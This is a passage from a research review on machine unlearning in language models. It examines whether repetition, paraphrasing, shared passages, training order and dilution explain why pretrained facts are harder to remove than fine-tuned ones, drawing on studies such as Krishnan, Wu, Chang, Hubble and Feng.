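The table below shows which kind of resistance each study measured and which of the seven usual differences between pretrained and fine-tuned facts the study left uncontrolled. These differences are order, number of exposures, wording, entanglement, size of the weight update, content, and whether an earlier checkpoint without the fact exists. None of the studies measured incidental forgetting.

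| Study | Pretrained and fine-tuned facts | Resistance measured | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Dates, exam questions and hazardous knowledge; invented birthdays | Recovery after suppression | All seven |
| Chew and colleagues | Real faces and landmarks; invented ones | Speed of suppression | All seven |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | Real facts; the same facts after fine-tuning | Suppression at fixed settings; damage to other facts | All except content; the fine-tuned model also knew the facts from pretraining |
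| Ma and colleagues | Celebrities; invented authors | Damage to other knowledge | All seven |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Celebrities; invented people | Suppression; damage to general ability | All seven, the number of people and possibly which weights changed |
| Li and colleagues | General facts; invented contracts | Suppression; damage to other facts | All seven, the size of the forget set and the type of question |
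| Shen and colleagues | General facts; invented contracts and authors | Suppression; damage to other facts | All seven and the number of facts unlearned at once |

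## Experiments on how often and in what words a fact was seen

A model has usually seen a pretrained fact far more often than a fine-tuned one, so repetition alone might explain why pretrained facts are harder to unlearn. Researchers can test this by keeping the training stage fixed and changing how often, or in how many wordings, the facts appear.

### Invented biographies, some repeated ten times as often

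Krishnan and colleagues generated 10,000 people with random attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They also made 60,000 question-answer pairs from the same attributes. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on this material for 100 epochs.

Half of the 10,000 people formed the retain set. The rest were split about equally into a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's; a low-count group; and a "utility" group for measuring side effects. The models were trained on biographies of everyone but on questions about only the retain set. By the end of training, they completed nearly all biographies correctly and scored about 80% on questions about people in the other three groups. Scores for the high-count group reached that level sooner but ended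 close to the rest, so unlearning started from similar scores.

In the unlearning step, Krishnan and colleagues trained the model for 20 epochs to stop answering questions about one attribute of the target group, and included questions about the retain set to protect that knowledge. This step used only questions, so the biographies can be used to test whether a fact survives in another format.

In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on the employer questions pushed the score well below 20% for both groups, so by that measure frequent and rare facts were equally easy to unlearn. But the model retained more knowledge of the frequent facts. When it had to complete biographies, its score was about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group.

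The method also lowered scores on questions about the utility group by 25%, while completion of that group's biographies fell by only 10%. Much of the damage was apparently to the models' general ability to answer this type of question.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for other attributes and model sizes, and for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. With the settings they used for these models, its forget loss is

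$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the brake on the ascent very weak. A one-token answer whose probability has fallen to 0.01 still receives about 77% of the weight it had at probability 1. In these runs SimNPO was therefore close to gradient ascent, and the agreement between the two methods is weaker corroboration than it might seem. Refusal training was the one exception to the pattern, since it left the biographies of both groups almost untouched.

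Two details limit what the experiment shows about repetition. First, Krishnan and colleagues drew a new template for each extra copy of a high-count biography, with 50 possible phrasings per attribute, so the high-count group had more wordings as well as more exposures. Second, they trained for 100 epochs, so even a low-count biography appeared at least 100 times. The experiment therefore compares hundreds of exposures with thousands, while a typical fine-tuned fact in unlearning research has about five. It does not test how resistance grows between five exposures and a hundred, the range that matters most for explaining the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts.

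### Why larger models hid more and lost less

In larger models, unlearning suppressed the answers to target questions more completely but removed less of the same information from biography completions. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that facts become harder to erase completely as model capacity increases.

A likely reason is that unlearning rewards the model for failing on certain questions, even if its weights still hold the answers. A large network probably has enough spare capacity to learn a change that affects only its responses to those questions. In a small network, questions and biographies share more of the same weights, so making the answer to a question less likely also damages recall of the biography. Krishnan and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this.

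The two larger models also had different settings, with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and a retain weight of 25, compared with $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and 20 for the two smaller ones. Gentler training changes the weights less, which by itself could have preserved more of the biographies. But it poorly explains the whole result, because it should also suppress the questions less, and the larger models suppressed them more.

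### Real facts counted in a training corpus

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining corpus is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that corpus. They sorted the facts into low-, medium- and high-count groups and unlearned either the low or the high group, using the medium group as the retain set.

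| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

For the same loss of general ability, scores on reworded questions fell less for high-count facts than for low-count ones. Even where scores fell, the model usually still recognised the fact. Krishnan and colleagues tested this by showing the model a question with its correct answer and comparing the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". For high-count facts, this score never dropped below 99%. A model that tended to reply "True" would also do well on this test, because every target pair is correct. But low-count facts scored worse on the same prompt, so that tendency cannot fully explain the result.

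The counts are rough. The low-count group includes Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello*, with 128 occurrences, because the search used the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. Counts can also be too high. For example, "MSNBC" and "news" often occur together in text that doesn't state any fact about MSNBC. Errors like these put some facts in the wrong group, so they have probably made the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.

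A more serious problem is that frequent facts may be easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Models had stored the rare facts nearly as often as the popular ones but recalled them directly much less reliably. If a model can only just recall a rare fact, a small change to the weights will make recall fail. The larger drop for OLMo's low-count facts could therefore be shallow suppression of facts that were already hard to recall. Krishnan and colleagues did not run the retraining test, which might have shown whether those facts were gone.

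The basic finding has some independent support. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that targets the directions in weight space along which the loss curves least. Common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed relatively little after the edit. But the ranking of relations comes from a different model and only approximates frequency.

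Repetition does not guarantee that a model will retain a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. Models forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

### Several wordings and shared passages

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one wording of each fact in some runs and three in others. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people, mostly family relations and biographical details, as well as TOFU's facts about invented authors. They then ran unlearning with wordings the model had not seen.

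They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors. For a task vector, one trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target facts, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta).$$

Wu and colleagues increased the strength of unlearning in steps and plotted the model's score on retained facts against its score on target facts, each as a share of its starting value. The area under this curve measures how selective the unlearning is. An area of 0.5 means that target and retained facts disappear at the same rate, and a larger area means that target facts disappear faster. The table shows this area for gradient ascent with three new wordings of each target fact.

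| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B, invented families | Gemma2-2B, invented families | Llama2-7B, invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings of target facts only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings of retained facts only | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Passages that mix target and retained facts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
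| The same kind of passage, unlearned as a whole | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Passages with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.60 | 0.57 | not tested |

Paraphrasing only the target facts made them harder to remove selectively, which fits the idea that seeing a fact in varied wording entrenches it. But paraphrasing all the facts made unlearning slightly more selective than using one wording throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases give the model's knowledge more structure, which makes a single fact easier to target.

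A simpler reading is that selectivity depends on how well the model has learned the targets compared with the facts around them. Extra wordings of a fact protect it from removal. When both the targets and the retained facts have extra wordings, the protection of the retained facts seems to matter at least as much as that of the targets.

This reading also fits the OLMo experiment, where the retain set was always the medium-count group, so high-count targets had appeared far more often than the retained facts and low-count targets far less often. Krishnan and colleagues may therefore have measured the effect of a target's frequency relative to the retained facts, rather than its absolute frequency. If so, high exposure counts alone cannot explain why removing one pretrained fact damages others, because the neighbouring facts have high counts too.

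The experiment varies wording and repetition together. Wu and colleagues kept the number of epochs the same, so a fact with three wordings was also seen three times as often as a fact with one (15 times rather than 5 in Llama2, and 24 rather than 8 in Gemma2). Separating the two effects would require showing the single wording as many times as the three wordings combined.

The benefit of paraphrasing everything is also small and not universal. In a June 2025 version of the study, Wu and colleagues reported that unlearning worked as well or better with paraphrasing in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of the comparisons used a second measure, which is higher when a model retains more knowledge in absolute terms, and models trained on paraphrases start with more knowledge. On the measure in the table, Llama3-8B did worse with paraphrases in three of six comparisons.

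Putting facts in the same passage had a much larger effect. When the fine-tuning data described each invented person in a single paragraph and Wu and colleagues tried to remove only some of its facts, the target and retained facts disappeared at about the same rate. A difference in how well the model learned the facts is unlikely to be the cause, because Llama2 gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.46 after training on passages and 0.47 after training on single sentences. The invented authors seem to be an exception under gradient ascent, at 0.58, but with task vectors they also fell to about 0.50.

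Unlearning worked better when it covered a person's whole paragraph, and also when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph. Wu and colleagues think interweaving facts in the text links them during training. They cite earlier work in which a model trained on paraphrased biographies stored all of a person's attributes in its representation of the person's name.

Much pretraining text resembles the mixed passages. A Wikipedia article, for example, puts a politician's birthplace, career and family in the same few paragraphs, often in the same sentence. In this experiment, a few epochs of fine-tuning on mixed passages were enough to make selective removal fail, so at least one form of resistance does not require pretraining.

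Wu and colleagues propose that developers separate sensitive facts from the rest when preparing their data. They acknowledge that someone who knows the targets in advance could delete them instead, but reply that many removal requests arrive only after a model is in use.

### Results that do not fit a simple rule about frequency

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between German and English, and added sets of 512 items to its training data. Some sets held ordinary sentence pairs and others held random ten-character strings. The items in each set appeared once, ten times or a hundred times. The researchers then applied gradient ascent to one set at a time, with no retain term, and compared the results with a model trained without the added items.

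Their account of repetition is inconsistent. In the overview of their experiments, they write that unlearning more strongly memorised examples damages the model more, but in the appendix they report that harder examples with more repetitions had slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and translation quality.

The appendix gives a reason for the better trade-offs. Gradient ascent can overshoot, leaving an example less likely than if the model had never trained on it. An often-repeated sentence starts with a higher probability, so its probability can fall further before this happens. The same amount of unlearning may therefore be too much for a sentence seen once and about right for one seen a hundred times. This explanation concerns how easily a method can stop without overshooting, not how much of a fact survives, so it doesn't contradict the biography result.

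The same training run included both sentences and random strings, with the same three repetition counts. One pass of gradient ascent over the sentences removed their advantage over unseen text but also damaged translation. The same pass over the random strings hardly affected translation, though it left the strings partly memorised. The model also got worse at training sentences similar to the ones being removed, but its performance on similar sentences it had never seen barely changed.

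Facts can therefore differ widely in how hard they are to remove, even when the number of exposures and the training stage are the same. Like Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, the random strings have little to do with anything else the model has learned. This may partly explain why the birthdays are easy to remove.

Work on image classifiers seems at first to point the other way from Krishnan and colleagues. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most methods struggle with examples that the model has memorised. They define memorisation as the effect of one example on the model's own prediction for it:

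$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $A(D)$ is the distribution of classifiers that training on dataset $D$ produces, and $D \setminus i$ is the same data without example $i$. The memorisation score is high for rare examples, such as an unusual or mislabelled picture, where the classifier predicts the given label only if it has trained on that picture. The score is close to zero for a typical picture of a cat, because the classifier can learn to recognise it from thousands of other cat pictures.

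The apparent conflict arises because the two groups are trying to remove different things. Zhao and colleagues want to remove the influence of particular examples, so their ideal is a model retrained without them. That model would still label a typical picture correctly, so even leaving the classifier unchanged counts as good unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues want to remove a fact altogether. If a thousand documents state that Paris is the capital of France, deleting one of them changes nothing, so by Zhao and colleagues' standard there is almost nothing to unlearn. The same repetition makes the fact itself hard to delete. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this memorisation score to build test sets of different difficulty, and it would be a mistake to read its "hard" examples as frequent ones.

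Zhao and colleagues also found that every method did worse as the forget and retain sets overlapped more in the classifier's internal representation. This finding carries over to language models more directly than their other one, and it is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found for shared passages. The effect of memorisation varied more between methods. Those that train on wrong labels did better on highly memorised examples and poorly on typical ones.

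A third complication is incidental forgetting. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400 pairs of biological terms and their identifiers from the Gene Ontology. Before training, the model already knew 43 of the pairs they tested. Over 20 epochs it got 24 of these wrong at least once. None of their three measures of popularity, taken from the biomedical literature and annotation databases, significantly predicted which ones. The only significant predictor was whether a pair was in the fine-tuning data. At any given epoch, pairs in the data had about a tenth of the risk of being forgotten that other pairs had.

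This result covers only 43 facts, so it is weak evidence that popularity does not matter. When popularity was measured by how often an identifier appears in medical articles, each standard step up cut the risk by an estimated two thirds. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 90% cut to a 16% increase, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect or none. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzed 50,000 training examples and found less forgetting of those that were more familiar to the model after pretraining.

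### How much repetition could explain

Repetition probably accounts for part of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. In both the biography and OLMo experiments, models retained more of the frequent facts after unlearning. The gap in exposures between pretraining and fine-tuning is often larger than the tenfold gap that produced a 20-point difference in the small GPT-2 model. Those 20 points don't show how much of Deeb and Roger's result comes from repetition, because Deeb and Roger measured how much knowledge returned after retraining, and none of the repetition studies did.

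Several findings suggest that repetition is not the only cause. Wu and colleagues made selective removal fail by changing how facts shared passages. Baluta and colleagues found large differences between kinds of content that had been seen equally often. In the DUET experiment, LLaMA's popular facts became easier to suppress after additional exposures in fine-tuning, although they should have become harder if only repetition mattered. A reasonable guess is that repetition helps a fact survive suppression, while the fact's ties to neighbouring facts determine how much else the model loses.

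Some evidence also suggests that models store the two kinds of memory differently. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining. It then used fine-tuning to insert secret strings until the model produced them with high probability. The probe scored these strings at or near chance at all seven depths tested. However, the number of exposures was not equal, and the five inserted strings did not share a detectable pattern with one another either, which may be because rapid training on a few strings is too little to create one.

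### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of repetition from that of training stage, researchers would have to assign invented, independent facts at random to pretraining or fine-tuning. Facts in both groups would appear equally often, in the same wordings and beside the same other facts. The researchers would then unlearn both groups and apply the retraining test. If repetition explains the difference, the two groups should have the same recovery rate at each exposure count, for example 5, 50 and 500. If pretraining facts still return more often, the stage or the order of training must be responsible.

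A model partly forgets a fact between widely spaced repetitions, so seeing two facts equally often will not make it know them equally well. The experiment therefore needs a second comparison, between facts that the model recalls equally well before unlearning. It also needs a third group of facts, learned in fine-tuning and followed by a long stretch of training on ordinary text, because fine-tuned facts are otherwise always the most recently learned. The researchers would also have to try a range of unlearning strengths on each group. Testing a model that never saw the facts would show the score expected from guessing.

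No 2026 study appears to have done this. Chew and colleagues come closest, matching real and invented concepts by subject matter but not by number of exposures.

Much of the expensive pretraining needed to compare pretrained and fine-tuned facts is already done. *Hubble* (2025) describes models of up to eight billion parameters, pretrained on as many as 500 billion tokens with test texts inserted at controlled rates, and standard models without the insertions. Memorisation rose with the number of copies. Someone could fine-tune a standard model on the same texts, with the same number of copies, and then unlearn the texts from both this model and the one pretrained on them. The question format would need to be chosen carefully, because when it differed from the inserted text, *Hubble*'s models in some cases did worse with more copies.

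*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added 152 million tokens from MUSE-News, a standard unlearning benchmark of news articles, to a pretraining run so that later studies could use them to test unlearning. Some articles appear once, some 10 times and some 100 times, either whole or cut into seven paragraphs. News articles are less suitable than random birthdays for the retraining test because one article often reveals facts in another.

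## Experiments that change when the training data is seen

Pretrained facts may be harder to remove simply because the model learned them early. Researchers have tested this by moving data from one point in training to another. Almost all of them measured incidental forgetting, so their results are only indirect evidence about deliberate unlearning.

### How a model gains and loses a fact during pretraining

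In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through pretraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo that had read about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and resumed the original training run from each. They added 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times verbatim, and forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

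After each step, the researchers measured the model's log-probability for the correct ending of a test sentence. Each exposure to a new fact raised it more in a model with seven billion parameters than in one with one billion, but the increase was no larger at later checkpoints, which had been trained on more text.

To describe how the gain then decayed, let $\ell_0$ be the log-probability before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ its highest value shortly after the last exposure, and $\ell_t$ its value $t$ steps after that peak. The share of the gain that the model keeps is

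$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_0}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_0}.$$

This share fell by about the same amount each time $t$ grew tenfold:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right).$$

The table gives the decay constant $a$ for the larger model, measured on sentences copied from the passages. A value of 0.25 means that the model loses a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps.

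| Exposures and learning rate | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, original learning rates | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrases, original learning rates | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Same words, one constant rate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrases, one constant rate | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In the first two rows, forgetting is slower at the last checkpoint because the updates were smaller. By then, the original schedule had cut the learning rate to about a third of its value at the first checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same rate, the most heavily trained one forgot at least as fast as the others, so more pretraining did not by itself make new facts more durable.

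Paraphrasing slowed forgetting in the first set of runs. It did not do so in the constant-rate runs, which also used a sixteenth of the original batch size, or in a third set, which combined the small batches with the original learning rates. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so paraphrasing may protect a fact less there than in pretraining.

On the fitted line for repeated text at the middle checkpoint, about 30% of the gain remains after 1,500 steps and none after roughly 105 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, ten evenly spaced exposures are 150 billion tokens apart, too far for the gains to accumulate, while a hundred are 15 billion apart, which is within the threshold. The threshold is a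 long extrapolation, because the researchers followed the model for only about six billion tokens after the passages stopped appearing.

If the decay continues in this way, a fact that appears once near the start of pretraining should be gone by the end. In that case, pretrained facts cannot be protected by being learned early, since early facts have the most time to fade.

### Text that appears only early in pretraining

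*Hubble* tested this prediction directly by pretraining six one-billion-parameter models with the same kinds of inserted text, including book passages, biographies and test questions, but placing the insertions in different phases of training. The models remembered text that had appeared only early less well than text that had appeared late, which runs against the idea that early knowledge is the most durable. *Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive text near the beginning of training if it must be included.

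Earlier evidence had suggested that the order of training data had no effect. *Pythia* (2023), the report on a family of models built for studying training, checked which sequences in the corpus a model could reproduce word for word. Sequences seen late in training were no more likely to be memorised than those seen early. The number of memorised sequences per batch followed a Poisson distribution, as expected when events occur independently at a constant rate.

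These two results need not conflict. The *Pythia* researchers did not control repetition, and much of the text that a model memorises word for word probably occurs many times in the corpus, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the passage. The *Hubble* developers knew where every copy was. Two later reviews also point to forgetting. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to forget early training examples unless they see them again, and attributes this to parameter drift, in which later updates overwrite earlier ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites work in which memorisation scores rise sharply at the end of training, but adds that repetition and recency together do not predict which sequences a model will memorise.

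Facts from real text show a similar mixture. In *LMEnt*, models acquired the most facts in the last interval of training, when the learning rate was lowest. These facts had the least time to fade before the researchers tested them, which may have made up for the smaller updates. However, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model could recall much of its factual knowledge early in the run, and that frequency in the corpus strongly predicted which facts it knew. The facts a model learns early are therefore mostly frequent ones, which keep appearing until the end of training. As a result, comparing early-learned with late-learned facts in an ordinary model largely means comparing frequent facts with rare ones.

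In the head-to-head experiments on removal, Borisiuk and colleagues kept only real facts that the model could already recall, and Ma and colleagues did the same with questions about celebrities. The model had therefore retained each of these facts through whatever training followed it. The invented facts went through no later training before removal, because unlearning began as soon as fine-tuning ended. Some of the apparent strength of pretrained facts may come from this selection, since the model had already forgotten the fragile ones during pretraining.

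### A rule learned and lost within one run

A model can also lose knowledge while its training data still contains the evidence for it. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model of 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", the model should prefer "she" to "he". It did so on 94% of held-out test items by step 925. By step 3,500, its score had fallen close to zero, although the training text had not changed. It still chose "he" after "Tom cried because".

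The title refers to grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to generalise after long training, but here the generalisation later disappeared. Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to displacement, in which a general preference for "he", which is more common than "she" in web text, gradually outweighed the rule about names. They tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" after girls' names. In both runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

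The same rule survived in all nine runs on a corpus of simple children's stories, which contains far more evidence for it, but in none of the runs on web text. The two corpora differ in many ways, so the researchers then edited the stories. When they changed every "she" after a girl's name to "he", all three models lost the rule. A second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", weakened as they replaced more of its supporting examples, and accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.67, 0.49, 0.29, 0.13 and finally 0.

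Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the rule by adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web corpus, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in the stories. No model recovered in a way that passed their checks. Concentrating the extra sentences before the point of collapse also failed. One model kept the rule while its training data included the extra sentences but lost it once they stopped. The added names differed from those in the test, so recovery required the model to generalise, which is harder than relearning particular examples.

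It is hard to say whether this is suppression or removal. The model still handled the sentences competently, which suggests that it had only come to prefer a different answer. But the gender of the name also became harder to read from the model's activations when it chose the pronoun, so the change was not limited to the output. Li and Sreedhar did not try anything like the retraining test on the collapsed models.

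A rule about pronouns also differs from most facts because nearly every document contains a strong competing pattern, whereas few texts name the wrong capital of France. The effect also depends on model size. It appeared in public Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters but had disappeared by 410 million. The experiment still establishes that a model can learn something early, apply it almost perfectly and then lose it in ordinary pretraining. Whether the model kept the rule depended on how often the evidence for it appeared relative to a competing pattern.

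### Moving post-training data into pretraining

The experiments so far suggest that early knowledge fades. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues found a benefit from early exposure in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, the most direct test of timing yet. They pretrained each model on general web text, post-trained it on a chosen collection, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned it on something unrelated, such as chemistry, to see how much of the music material it would retain.

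The main models had 135 million parameters and read about ten billion tokens in pretraining. The researchers varied the fraction $\lambda$ of the music collection that they mixed into pretraining, using 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The full collection had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even at 100% it was at most about 3% of what the model read. They recorded two losses on music text that the model had never seen:

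$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{post}}; \text{music}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ft}}; \text{music}).$$

The first uses the weights just after post-training and the second the weights after the chemistry stage.

In one set of runs, every model was post-trained on the whole collection until it stopped improving. The immediate loss was then almost the same for every $\lambda$, but the retained loss could differ considerably. Models that had seen more of the collection in pretraining forgot less of it while learning chemistry.

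Models with a higher $\lambda$ had also trained on more music in total, so a second set of runs held the amount fixed. Each model trained on the collection once, with a fraction $\lambda$ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. As more of the data moved into pretraining, the immediate loss now got worse, but the retained loss still improved. Feng and colleagues describe the best split as between the extremes, though their account of the results suggests that this depends on the goal, since retention alone would favor putting more of the data in pretraining.

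This is surprising given the work on decay. A model that reads all its music text in post-training reads it immediately before the chemistry, yet it ends up with a worse loss on music than a model that read the same text scattered through pretraining. One difference is that Chang and colleagues tracked single facts that appeared at most ten times. A model reading 300 million tokens about music meets the same notation and vocabulary repeatedly, so each passage refreshes what it learned from earlier ones. "Early exposure" also means spreading the data through pretraining, so part of it may arrive quite late in that stage. The model with early exposure benefits from repeated contact over a long period, which is also how models learn well-known facts.

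The benefit appeared in all four combinations of post-training and fine-tuning data that Feng and colleagues tried at this size. But at one billion parameters, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the instructions and learning the new task when the post-training data was FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. It did help with Tulu 3, a more modern instruction collection.

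Their finding that models forget familiar examples less comes from a larger public model, OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining data they could not control. They measured familiarity by the base model's loss on each instruction example, counting lower loss as more familiar, and then fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry. Among examples that the instruction-trained version predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. The pattern also held within each source of examples. But low loss can also mean that the text is generic and easy to predict, so it does not prove that the model had been trained on similar material in pretraining.

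### What early exposure implies for unlearning

Training a model on chemistry text does not target what it knows about music, so any loss of that knowledge is a side effect. Gradient ascent on music text directly targets the model's predictions about music, because it computes its updates from them. Knowledge that training on chemistry leaves mostly intact may therefore be fully vulnerable to gradient ascent.

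Feng and colleagues' explanation strengthens this concern. In their simplified mathematical model, early exposure lets the network build separate features for the post-training subject, and later training does not change these features because it never activates them. An unlearning method would activate them. If the explanation is right, early exposure could make a subject easier to remove without damaging other knowledge, since its features would overlap less with those for other subjects. Nobody appears to have run an unlearning method on models that differ only in $\lambda$.

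The results may be more useful for explaining why forgotten facts return. Unlearning by fine-tuning is itself late training. It teaches the model to withhold certain answers, a behaviour that nothing in pretraining prepared it for. Feng and colleagues found that later fine-tuning most erodes behaviour learned only in post-training. This fits Deeb and Roger's retraining results, in which further training on other facts undid the suppression of pretrained knowledge. It does not explain why the birthdays stayed forgotten, unless gradient difference had actually removed them.

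Another limitation is that loss on unseen music text measures general competence in the subject, which a model could keep while losing many specific facts.

### Timing or dilution

Apart from when it is seen, pretraining text differs from fine-tuning text in being mixed with a great deal of other material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this mixing matters. The title refers to the belief that fine-tuning a general model is always the cheapest way to specialise it.

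In one experiment, researchers pretrained models of one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, drawing up to 5% of these from one of three specialised collections, on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each collection had about 300 million tokens, so at 5% the model went through it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection and stopped when the loss on unseen text from it began to rise. Compared with models trained on the collection only in fine-tuning, the final loss was 0.8% lower for chemistry, 1.5% lower for proofs and 2.0% lower for music. The models also lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed less adjustment.

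The results on overfitting are more interesting than these modest gains for understanding how facts enter a model. A model overfits when it improves on its training text but not on new text of the same kind. The model that had already gone through the music collection 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than the model being trained on it for the first time. Baek and colleagues suggest that the surrounding web text keeps the model from memorising the collection. The number of exposures is evidently a poor guide to their effect on the weights unless we also know how concentrated they were.

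Baek and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit during fine-tuning through replay, which means mixing general text back into the data. Replacing 10 or 20% of the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap. They conclude that the point in training at which the data is introduced has a lasting effect. This does not quite follow, because the comparison changes dilution as well as timing. The specialised collection still makes up 80% of the text with 20% replay, compared with 5% or less in pretraining.

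Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the effect of seeing data early from the effect of diluting it with other text. With only 30 million tokens of music, mixing the collection in from the start stopped being useful in long runs, because the model repeated it too often. It worked better to pretrain on 180 billion tokens of general text and then give 1% of the last 20 billion to music, which amounts to about seven passes through the collection. A mixture that included music from the start, at 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, also gave about seven passes but did not do as well. Music was heavily diluted in both runs, but it was ten times as concentrated in the run that added it late, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. It also concerns a small dataset. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent advantage of early exposure comes from spreading the data thinly among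 other text.

The same doubt applies to Feng and colleagues' fixed-exposure runs, where moving data into pretraining also diluted it. They found that replay helped in the smaller models, but at one billion parameters it did little without early exposure. However, they too replayed no more than 10% general text. A cleaner test would train three models on the collection at the same low concentration, placing it near the beginning of pretraining in one, near the end in another, and in a post-training stage heavily mixed with general text in the third.

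The learning rate normally changes over a pretraining run and again in fine-tuning, so moving a document to a different point in training also changes the size of the update it produces.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

A model that has pretrained for longer can lose more when its weights are changed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if further training made knowledge firmer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model improved steadily with more text. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored about the same as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

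To find out why, the researchers trained small models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the noise and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights at the start of training. For the same amount of noise, models trained on more text lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer training improves the model but also makes it more fragile, and eventually the added fragility outweighs the improvement.

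Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. The relevant quantity is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, a change of length $d$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\, d^2,$$

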